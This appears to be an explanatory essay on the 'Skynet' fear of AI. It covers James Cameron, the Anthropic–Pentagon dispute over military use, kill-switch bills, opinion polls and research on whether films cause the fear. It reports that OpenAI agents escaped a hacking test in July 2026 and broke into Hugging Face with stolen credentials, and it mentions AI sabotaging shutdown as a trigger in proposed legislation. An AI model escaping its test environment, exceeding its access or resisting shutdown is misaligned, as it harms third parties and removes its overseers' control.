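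Cameron's argument resembles the one Norbert Wiener made in 1960 about machines too fast to interrupt, and it does not require them to be conscious. WTOP doubts that he meant the film as a warning in 1984, and repeats the legend that the idea came to him in a fever dream. He has issued warnings since. "The Skynet problem," he said in a 2024 video, "is an actual thing." In September of that year he joined the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, so he evidently does not object to AI in general. In August 2025 he told *Rolling Stone* that a "*Terminator*-style apocalypse" was still possible if people connected AI to nuclear weapons. He thought a person should perhaps keep the final say, but added that people make mistakes too and had already come close to starting a nuclear war. His remarks from 2023 also keep being reported as news. In September 2026, Canal 26 reported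 that Cameron had warned the world again, but it quoted the 2023 interview.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the White House announced afterwards that they had affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The announcement does not mention Skynet, but the Skynet story begins with humans handing that decision to a machine.

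Their pledge is short, includes no means of verification, and covers only the final decision. A president could keep that decision and still depend on software to detect incoming missiles. Such software gave a false alarm in November 1979.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had meanwhile become a large customer of AI companies. In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a platform to give more than three million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the services to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a hostile account of this policy, describes the quarrel it led to with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models it bought for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow it to use Claude for mass surveillance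 of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon declared it a "supply-chain risk" and removed its products. Anthropic's attempts to overturn the ban have had mixed results.

The two sides disagreed mostly about who should set limits on the military use of AI, and neither side's argument depended on a machine that turns against its owners. In the 1991 film, by contrast, the contractor Cyberdyne attaches no conditions to what it sells. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary, but that current models were not reliable enough for them. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement.

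### How 22 July 2026 became "Skynet Day"

The most prominent use of the name so far came after AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Accounts of the affair often mix up its dates, which run as follows:

- 11–13 July 2026: the agents attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report of August.
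- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack. It says that an autonomous AI agent system carried it out, but doesn't know whose.
- 21 July: OpenAI says that the agents were its own.
- 22 July: the date that people later call "Skynet Day".
- 26 July: the Associated Press publishes its article about the name.

The attack was therefore over more than a week before Skynet Day. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet given the attack's exact date. The date of 22 July was most likely chosen because that was when most people heard the news. Pearl (2026), in *Hugging Face Said Last Week It Was Attacked*, reported OpenAI's admission at 8:01 p.m. US Eastern time, when it was already 22 July in Europe and Asia. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, posted that he had told his colleagues "yesterday" to remember the moment as "the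 first true AI safety incident".

It is less clear who came up with the name. The Associated Press writers, Laurie Kellman and Lindsey Bahr, called it "the new shorthand", and their article ran under headlines such as ABC7's *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’* attributes the name to social media, and HotNews' *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?*, a Romanian report, says it arose online. None of them identifies who used it first, so it is hard to tell how common the phrase was before a news agency spread it worldwide. The label soon led to errors about when the attack happened. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly dates the attack itself to 22 July, as does Kurir's *"Skynet" ponovo u centru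 pažnje zbog AI incidenta*, a Serbian newspaper report.

Kellman and Bahr thought the film now looked "more like a forecast" because an AI system had acted in ways its makers had not expected and had escaped. They also drew other comparisons, including one to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that work out how to open a door. But they said plainly that Skynet was "not at hand" and that its cyborgs remained fictional. Most of the real examples in their article are military and concern software that suggests targets to the Israeli armed forces. These are closer to Skynet's job in the film than the break-in is, since no army had given the OpenAI agents anything to defend. The version in Hürriyet Daily News leaves out the "not at hand" passage but keeps the later sentence about the cyborgs being fictional.

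Other people objected to how the story was told. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI was continuing a publicity campaign it had begun in 2019, when it declared its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. In his view, a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel argued that saying a model "went rogue" blames the model, when OpenAI could have said that it had botched an experiment. Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, wrote that problems were emerging in the company's account.

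Thickstun's criticism applies better to OpenAI's wording than to the event. Hugging Face had announced five days earlier that an AI agent system had attacked it. It did not yet know that OpenAI was involved and had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. Klingebiel has more evidence on his side. Security experts blamed a test environment that OpenAI had failed to seal off properly, and The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat had been contained. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he was flying to San Francisco for "a little chat with that 'rogue agent'". He then asked OpenAI for the agents' records and $100 million of computing power to help people build defences.

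The newsletter Platformer, by contrast, complained of "AI denialism". It considered the attack the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system planning and carrying out anything of the kind. The disagreement continued into late October, when Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that journalists had believed the industry too readily. He wrote that the agents had not really been "hacking" but had simply followed a logical path that nobody had closed. He is right that OpenAI should have closed that path, but entering another company's servers with stolen credentials is hacking by any ordinary definition.

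### Kill switches in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, a day after Skynet Day. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down, suspend access or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order these steps in an emergency, for example if an AI system sabotaged attempts to shut it down or caused at least ten deaths. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu argued that humans should be in control and able to turn off an AI that goes rogue. Moran said that AI would and should keep advancing (Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

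Townhall's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), a column on a conservative website, made fun of the bill. It described the switch as protection in case AI "turns into Skynet and decides to slaughter the human race", and supposed that the government could also use it if a machine built time-travelling robots to kill John Connor, the future resistance leader. According to the headline, officials could shut down AI "on a Whim". Whether officials could misuse an emergency power in this way is a reasonable question, regardless of the films.

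On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his own kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which left the switch with the companies instead of the government. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy feared that a model able to improve itself could escape human control. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the issue. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

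The next day's headlines referred to the film. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) described the Senate as grappling with "Terminator" fears. Lower (2026), in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, reported that Republican leaders regarded the alarm about AI as a political hoax. Both kill-switch bills address part of the Skynet story, the failed shutdown. But Paul's objection was about how many ordinary programs such a law would cover, and a comparison with the Terminator doesn't answer it.

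The Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* again applied the Skynet comparison to the armed forces. The article reported a statement by Troy Meink, the American air force secretary, that the United States could not afford to lose the AI race. It argued that, after the Hugging Face break-in, military AI might also escape human control, and said this called up the nightmare of *Terminator 2* and Skynet. Senator Richard Blumenthal made the same point without mentioning the film, saying that a runaway AI was as much a risk for the Pentagon as for any other organisation.

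### One film, opposite conclusions

On his podcast in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked Musk how likely it was that machines would take over the world as in the *Terminator* films. Musk said 10 or 20 percent within ten years. GovTech's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI* reports that Cruz thought the risk was worth taking in order to beat China. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, he would rather they were American. Cruz and Cameron both assume that other countries will build these weapons if the United States does not. Cameron thinks this makes the situation dangerous, while Cruz sees it as the reason to go ahead. The first two films don't show which of them is right, because neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has a Skynet in them.

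Cruz's reasoning works only if American killer robots would obey Americans. In the film they don't, which is presumably why he told it as a joke. Other people joke about Skynet to make a serious complaint. WTOP quotes a Reddit user who said Skynet had arrived with "a pleasant name (Lavender)", referring to the Israeli system that scores people as possible militants. Unlike the Townhall column, which mocks people who are afraid, he was mocking the people who use the system.

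Politicians can also take either side without referring to the film. On 30 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents do and was tired of hearing about "the end of the world, but don't blame us", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. Klingebiel objected to the phrase "went rogue" for nearly the same reason. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In the December speech covered by Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, he based his fear for the human race on warnings from AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

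People now also use the name Skynet for a different kind of event. Selva's argument and the nuclear pledge were about decisions that people might deliberately give to machines. In July 2026, nobody had decided to let the agents into Hugging Face, and people regained control within days. Both uses reflect the worry that people won't be able to intervene in time, which is also in the 1991 film. The idea that machines will find humans inefficient played no part in Selva's argument, Cameron's argument or the kill-switch bills.

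## How many people share the fear, and do films cause it?

How many people share the fear depends on what pollsters ask. In September 2026, 73 percent of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, 33 percent thought AI carried a high risk of human extinction. In a poll of voters a few months earlier, only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues. Films have given people a way to talk about the fear, but the evidence that they cause it is weak, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

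Surveys can measure whether people have heard that machines might take control, whether the idea worries them, whether they think it will happen, and whether it matters more to them than other problems. The share of people who say yes can differ widely between these questions. For example, nearly everyone has heard that an asteroid could hit the Earth, but few people expect it and hardly anyone lets it affect their vote.

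### What people worried about in the autumn of 2026

By September most Americans had at least heard the warnings. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

The 73 percent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It combines the 38 percent who were "very concerned" that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival with the 35 percent who were "somewhat concerned". Even mild concern is enough to be counted in the total, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat without expecting it to happen.

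Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, which is the Skynet fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order from a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

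From 3 to 6 November, the research company Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears that AI might escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18 percent called them definitely justified, 41 percent rather justified, and 31 percent exaggerated. (The newspaper puts the total who considered them justified at "more than 60 percent", but its figures add up to 59.) The share who considered the fears justified rose with age, from 49 percent among people under 30 to 68 percent among those over 60.

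In the United States, young people seem to be more worried than older people. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than those over 60 (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). This may not reflect a difference between the United States and Russia, because the two polls used different questions. Respondents in the Russian poll judged whether a fear was reasonable, and a pensioner can call a fear reasonable without feeling it.

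The AP-NORC poll also found that about 8 in 10 Americans considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would probably argue for the opposite, so questions about particular decisions are more informative. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) asked such questions in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, a June survey of 3,488 American adults. Respondents were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks, but most did not want it to work without human oversight. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with its use for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 30 percent were comfortable. Of all the tasks in the survey, respondents were least willing to let AI decide on health insurance claims.

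These people object to a transfer of control, and their reasons may have nothing to do with a revolt. A patient who wants a doctor to check the computer's diagnosis probably thinks the computer might be wrong. A patient making an insurance claim might not trust the company's software even if it works perfectly, because the patient and the company want different things.

Press coverage can make this kind of caution sound more dramatic. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* says that 84 percent of Britons "fear handing too much control over to AI agents". That figure, from a Censuswide survey of 2,000 adults, includes everyone who would give AI moderate, low or no access to their lives. In the same survey, 27 percent were happier for AI to prepare things and wait for their approval, an arrangement many people would want with a new assistant. Nineteen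 percent called AI a threat to humanity.

People who choose their own words rarely describe anything like Skynet. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) covers a survey in which 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI for society as high. Pew then asked them for their main reason:

- 27 percent said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy.
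- 18 percent mentioned false or unreliable information.
- 17 percent doubted that people could control AI.
- 11 percent mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

About a tenth of all the adults in the survey mentioned control, and even they may not have been thinking of machines that resist human control. Pew's example is a man in his sixties who wrote that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI", then complained about policies and legislation.

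### How many people think it will happen

The 33 percent figure for extinction comes from an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, which covered several possible consequences of AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each. Hacking of secure computer systems ranked first at 73 percent, followed by the loss of many jobs (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62 percent) and growing economic inequality (54 percent). Extinction ranked last, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of it.

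The 62 percent of Americans who see a high risk of dependence on machines share Samuel Butler's worry. They are nearly twice as numerous as those who see a high risk of extinction. Their worry also resembles the most common answer in Pew's survey, where people wrote about lost skills in their own words. Most Americans therefore seem to find it more believable that machines would gain control through human dependence than through a missile attack.

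Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought this almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Public First also put the question to more than two thousand people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55 and 65 percent in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12 percent thought destruction almost certain, a smaller share than in the United States.

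It is hard to believe that one American adult in six is really almost certain that humanity is doomed. Some respondents probably picked the top of the scale to show how much they dislike AI, or because the news that week was full of warnings from people who worked at the AI company Anthropic. The poll results don't distinguish these respondents from those who meant their answer.

Comparing the polls with each other is also risky, because they asked different questions. In a poll from late May and June, 27 percent of registered voters said extinction was likely. In September, 37 percent of adults saw either a significant risk of extinction or near certainty, and in an October poll 33 percent saw a high risk. The differences in wording could easily account for the whole movement. Where a pollster repeated its own question, opinion had moved less than one might expect from the news. Quinnipiac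 found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September.

Asking people about extinction is also an imperfect way to measure the Skynet fear. A person who expects terrorists to use AI to design a disease will say that extinction is likely, even though no machine takes control. Extinction will seem unlikely to someone who expects machines to rule but to keep people alive and reasonably comfortable.

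### Where the fear ranks

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2 percent thought it likely and listed AI.

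"Don't care" may be too harsh. Voters usually name problems that affect them now and that a politician might do something about. A belief that people can state in a survey without consequence can also be shallow, as most people's opinions about distant disasters are. The poll also came before the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings, so the share who put AI near the top could well have risen since.

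People rank AI safety much higher when the other options are also about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, they considered human control about as important as protecting workers. Both ranked well ahead of competing with China, which slightly fewer than half rated highly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23 percent thought the reverse. A politician could read these polls as strong support for regulating AI, or could conclude from Jain's that voters will not punish anyone for failing to regulate it.

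### Thirty years of newspaper articles

Few pollsters asked about AI before the 2010s, so evidence of earlier fear has to come from other sources. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) uses *The New York Times*. Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph and mark which hopes and concerns it expressed.

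One of the concerns was "loss of control", defined as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, with "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as the example. (*Ex Machina* is a 2014 film about a robot that deceives people in order to escape.) The share of AI articles that expressed this concern more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Because this is a share, the much larger number of AI articles after 2009 doesn't by itself explain the increase.

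It rests on only 231 mentions over thirty years, fewer than eight a year. A paragraph counted as a mention if at least one of the three workers who read it voted for it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that about 81 percent of the marked paragraphs expressed it. If the rule was equally accurate for loss of control, more than forty of the 231 mentions were mistakes. Requiring a second vote would have removed the mistakes in the military category, but also two-fifths of the correct cases.

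Skynet was only an example of the category, so the count of 231 doesn't measure how often the newspaper wrote about Skynet. One article in the category, from 2009, reported on computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control over computers, in jobs from waging war to talking to customers on the phone. Throughout the period, coverage of AI as a whole was optimistic two to three times as often as it was pessimistic. Newspaper articles also show what journalists chose to write, which may be quite different from what their readers believed.

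### Four hopes and four fears in Britain

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) is the most useful older survey of the public. It covered 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, weighted to represent the population, and showed those who had heard of AI eight short statements about what it might do.

The statements came from a theory that Cave and Dihal had developed from English-language stories about intelligent machines. They had concluded that these stories contain four hopes, each of which can turn into a fear. People hope to live forever, but might become more machine than human. They want to be free of work, but might end up unneeded. They want machines that satisfy every desire, but might come to prefer them to other people. They want powerful weapons to protect these gains, but the weapons might turn on them. Cave and Dihal call the last hope "dominance" and the matching fear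 "uprising", and these two make up most of the Skynet story.

People in the survey said which statements they had heard in the media or in conversation. They also rated each statement from 1 to 10 on how excited or concerned it made them, and again on how likely it was to come true. For each rating, the table counts answers in the three scores at the relevant end of the scale.

| Statement about AI | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
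|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: medicine might let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: people might become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease: computers might take over more everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: people might rely too much on machines, which replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification: AI might be the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
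| Alienation: people might prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons might strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers might become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |

Obsolescence scored higher than uprising on all three measures, by 11 points on recognition, 6 on concern and 5 on likelihood. The gap was wider when people considered their own lives. Between 33 and 40 percent, depending on age, expected obsolescence to affect them personally, compared with 20 to 23 percent for uprising. Still, nearly twice as many people thought an uprising likely as thought it unlikely, and only 7 percent found the idea exciting.

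Both statements have problems. The uprising statement is only that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It doesn't mention a revolt, and someone could agree with it while thinking only of computers that beat people at chess. The obsolescence statement is about people becoming "over reliant on machines" and machines replacing the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. Cave and colleagues admit that the last part overlaps with alienation because of an oversight. The statement also combines job losses with the dependence on machines that Butler described, so we can't tell which worried people more.

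Cave and colleagues had meant dominance, or stronger military AI, as a hope, but twice as many people were concerned about it as were excited by it. Forty-two percent thought it likely, so more Britons expected people to build such weapons than expected computers to become more powerful than humans.

At the end of the survey, 61.8 percent of respondents said they did not feel able to influence how AI develops. Some thought they were too old for anyone to listen to them. Others thought technology would advance whatever anyone did, or that nobody would ask for their opinion. One respondent wrote that governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs" making AI.

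This may help to explain Jain's result, since there is little point in ranking a problem highly if nothing can be done about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in 2026 that he had no way to control where AI was going, and that it was "going to evolve".

### What the surveys say about films

Theusch is also one of the few people in these surveys who mentioned the film. "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody," he said, adding that people relate to that. But when the reporters asked for his main concern, he talked about jobs, including his own, and imagined self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. His fear about jobs seems to come from his work, and he seems to have used the film to describe a different fear.

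One question in the British survey gives a rough idea of what comes to mind when people think of AI. Respondents were asked to describe AI as they would to a friend, and only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*.

This is weak evidence against the idea that films cause the fear. Nobody asked the respondents where their ideas came from, and someone who avoids swimming because of *Jaws* would probably not mention the film when explaining to a friend what a shark is. A quarter of the answers mentioned robots. Films explain this better than the software most people were using at the time, though some respondents may have been thinking of factories. Cave and colleagues rightly say that the 14 answers are too few to support a conclusion.

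In the same survey, more men than women had heard the uprising statement, 48 percent against 39. Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because science fiction was written mainly for boys for most of its history. People with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard it, 39 percent against 47 percent of people who were better off. Tabloid coverage would lead us to expect the opposite, because they read tabloids more, and British tabloids often print pictures of the Terminator's metal skeleton beside even harmless stories about AI. Neither comparison shows that people who had heard of the idea were more afraid.

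The timing of the fear does not fit the films very well. According to Fast and Horvitz, the link between AI and science fiction in *The New York Times* was strongest in the early 1990s, around the time of *Terminator 2*. Concern about loss of control grew much later, when computers were getting better at recognising speech and images. The comparison is limited because the study starts in 1986 and includes no articles from before the first film.

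More recent polls show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the last *Terminator* film came out in 2019. Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, reaching 55 percent in 2026. They were born after the first two films came out, though they could have watched them later.

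These people have also had plenty of contact with real AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024. Most adults will have formed some opinion of AI from using it or from watching colleagues and children use it. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, and the Terminator films are unlikely to be the reason.

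The news is another possible cause of the fear. In September 2026 the polling company Opinium found that almost one in four Britons had stopped using AI or were using it less because of recent warnings that it could one day threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had only cut down. People can misjudge why they changed their behaviour, and some may have wanted a respectable reason to give up a tool they didn't like. Still, the warnings they had in mind came from King Charles and from researchers at AI companies.

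### Why watching and worrying may go together

Suppose a survey found that people who have seen many films about hostile machines are more afraid of AI. The films could have frightened them, or people who already find intelligent machines alarming may be drawn to such films. Something else, such as an interest in technology, could also lead people both to watch more science fiction and to read more about the risks of AI.

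A survey can reduce the last problem by comparing people of the same age, sex and education, but it can't measure everything that might matter. Surveying the same people twice would be unlikely to solve it either, because most adults first encountered the Terminator long before any researcher asked them about AI. Researchers can solve it with an experiment in which they choose at random who sees or reads the fiction, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

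Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closest to testing the *Terminator* claim in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on what Americans thought of fully autonomous weapons. They found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more strongly opposed to such weapons. This is a correlation, so it has the problems just described. For the experiment, they reminded some people of popular culture before asking for their opinion. Among the heaviest consumers of science fiction, the reminder strengthened the link between watching the films and opposing the weapons.

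The experiment indicates that reminding people of films can affect their answers if they know a lot of them. It doesn't establish the more common claim that watching the films makes people afraid, because participants weren't randomly assigned films to watch. Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from expecting machines to take over.

In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), Shyam Sundar, Frank Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung found nearly the opposite for robots in general. They asked 379 older adults, with an average age of 66, about the robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who recalled more robots were less anxious about real ones. People who recalled humanlike robots, or robots they felt sorry for, also had more positive attitudes. Films have many lovable robots as well as murderous ones, and someone who remembers R2-D2 fondly may be willing to let a machine help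 around the house.

This study was also a survey, though it is often mentioned together with experiments, so it can't establish which came first. Films may have made the participants comfortable with robots, or people who like robots may remember more of them.

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel randomly assigned 75 people to read a short science fiction story, an information leaflet, or nothing before meeting a humanlike robot. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did. The experiment was small and measured first impressions of one robot, so it provides little evidence about nuclear command. But it shows that fiction about robots can calm people, and that the effect depends on the story.

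Testing whether the *Terminator* films cause the fear would be difficult because most people already know what Skynet did. Researchers could show the 1991 film to half of a group and something unrelated to the other half, then ask everyone about AI a month later. But they would be measuring the effect of watching the film once more, which is probably much smaller than the effect of growing up with it. They could look for people who have never heard of the Terminator, but such people are likely to be unusual in other ways.

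Films can't be the original cause of the fear, because Butler expressed it in a letter in 1863, more than thirty years before cinema began.

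## Why does the fear return with each wave of automation?

The fear probably keeps coming back mainly because each wave of automation gives machines some decisions that people used to make. That can't be the whole reason, because machines have taken over many decisions without alarming anybody, and a transfer of control doesn't explain why people picture a revolt. Other writers have attributed the fear to worry about jobs, people's lack of say over technology, the power of corporations, the history of slavery, a habit of seeing minds in machines, or the profit in a frightening story. If they are right, the fear should be stronger at some times and in some places than in others, which we can check against what happened.

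### Worry about jobs and upheaval

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, thinks fears about AI are probably "a proxy" for the upheaval that digital technology is bound to cause. He compared digital technology to printing, which weakened people's trust in institutions and led to centuries of turmoil, and thought it was having the same effect faster. In *Waiting for Skynet*, a 2018 essay first written for the US National Intelligence Council, he called Skynet a "caricature" of the moment when computers become more intelligent than people. He noticed that the Skynet plot had gone from "enjoyable kitsch" to a matter for serious debate, and suspected that American culture had changed.

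Lewis himself was not worried about jobs. Large companies once employed rooms full of people to do sums on adding machines, until mainframe computers replaced them. If machines destroyed jobs for good, he wrote, Manhattan would be full of poor people offering to do sums for food.

Most of the rise in concern about AI among Americans over 30 came between 2021 and 2023, while average unemployment fell from 5.3 to 3.6 percent. If the fear stood in for worry about jobs, it should fall when unemployment falls. People also have little need to express that worry indirectly. Nearly twice as many Americans tell pollsters they see a high risk of job losses from AI as see a high risk of extinction. The truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* and then talked about self-driving trucks is the kind of person Lewis had in mind, but he is only one example.

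Lewis's own claim is harder to test because it is about disruption in general. Almost any decade since the invention of the steam engine would count as disruptive, so we can't use disruption to explain why the fear was stronger in some decades than in others.

### Technology that nobody seems to steer

Physicists, economists and biologists kept writing that technology was out of control. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) called this idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asked why so many intelligent people believed it.

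Winner argued that people's experience no longer matched three ordinary assumptions about tools: that people understand what they make, that they control it, and that tools are neutral, serving whatever purpose the user has. Hardly anyone understands more than a small part of the technology they depend on. Large systems such as motorways and weapons programmes seem to grow by themselves. Tools also change what their users want. He called this "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to match the available technical means. For example, a school might stop teaching whatever its marking software can't mark.

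People who have no part in directing a system may well see its movements as signs of a will. Winner read robot stories this way, arguing that the life in the machine is human life, which people have put into it and now meet as something alien. Karl Marx had similarly described factories as a "mechanical monster" with the workers as its appendages. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", people live underground and depend on a vast Machine for everything. One of them realises that they can no longer make it do what they want.

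The idea of runaway technology also makes a convenient excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used it to explain part of the Nazi regime's crimes. Winner did not accept the apology, but he thought it revealing that so many readers had. Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American arms industry, distrusted the idea for a related reason. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote, and he thought people would do better to identify those in charge. Winner admitted the danger was real but still thought it worth asking "What governs?" as well as "Who governs?" *Reframing Technocracy* (2018) took up the first question again four decades later.

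If Winner is right, the people with the least say over technology should be the most inclined to see it as having a will of its own. Cave and colleagues found that most Britons felt unable to influence AI, but that this feeling was unrelated to which stories about AI they had heard. This doesn't quite test Winner's claim, because people can hear a story without believing it. Some of the answers do sound like Winner's examples, such as one person's comment that "That shit's out of the bottle now."

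A bigger problem for Winner is that many of the loudest warnings have come from people with far more say than the rest of us, including Elon Musk and researchers at AI companies. Winner had a partial answer, writing that he had never met a bureaucrat or expert who did not complain of having no real power. An engineer who expects a rival to build the machine anyway may feel as helpless as a customer. But if engineers and billionaires also count as powerless, it is hard to think of anyone whose calm or alarm could prove Winner wrong.

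Companies may encourage this helplessness. According to *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, calling AI inevitable makes it seem to advance independently of human activity. A salesman who says AI is coming whether people like it or not probably wants to hurry the customer, but his claim also resembles the story in robot films, where people can't stop the machines.

### The corporation as the machine

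In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries. The AI keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields, leaving no room for people. Chiang thought this machine was less like Skynet than like an ordinary corporation, which also pursues one goal and has no insight into the harm it does. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes him as saying that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

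The modern argument that AI could be dangerous did not begin with Silicon Valley's capitalists, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He traced it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought had been living in Chicago at the time. Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers took the argument seriously before the billionaires did.

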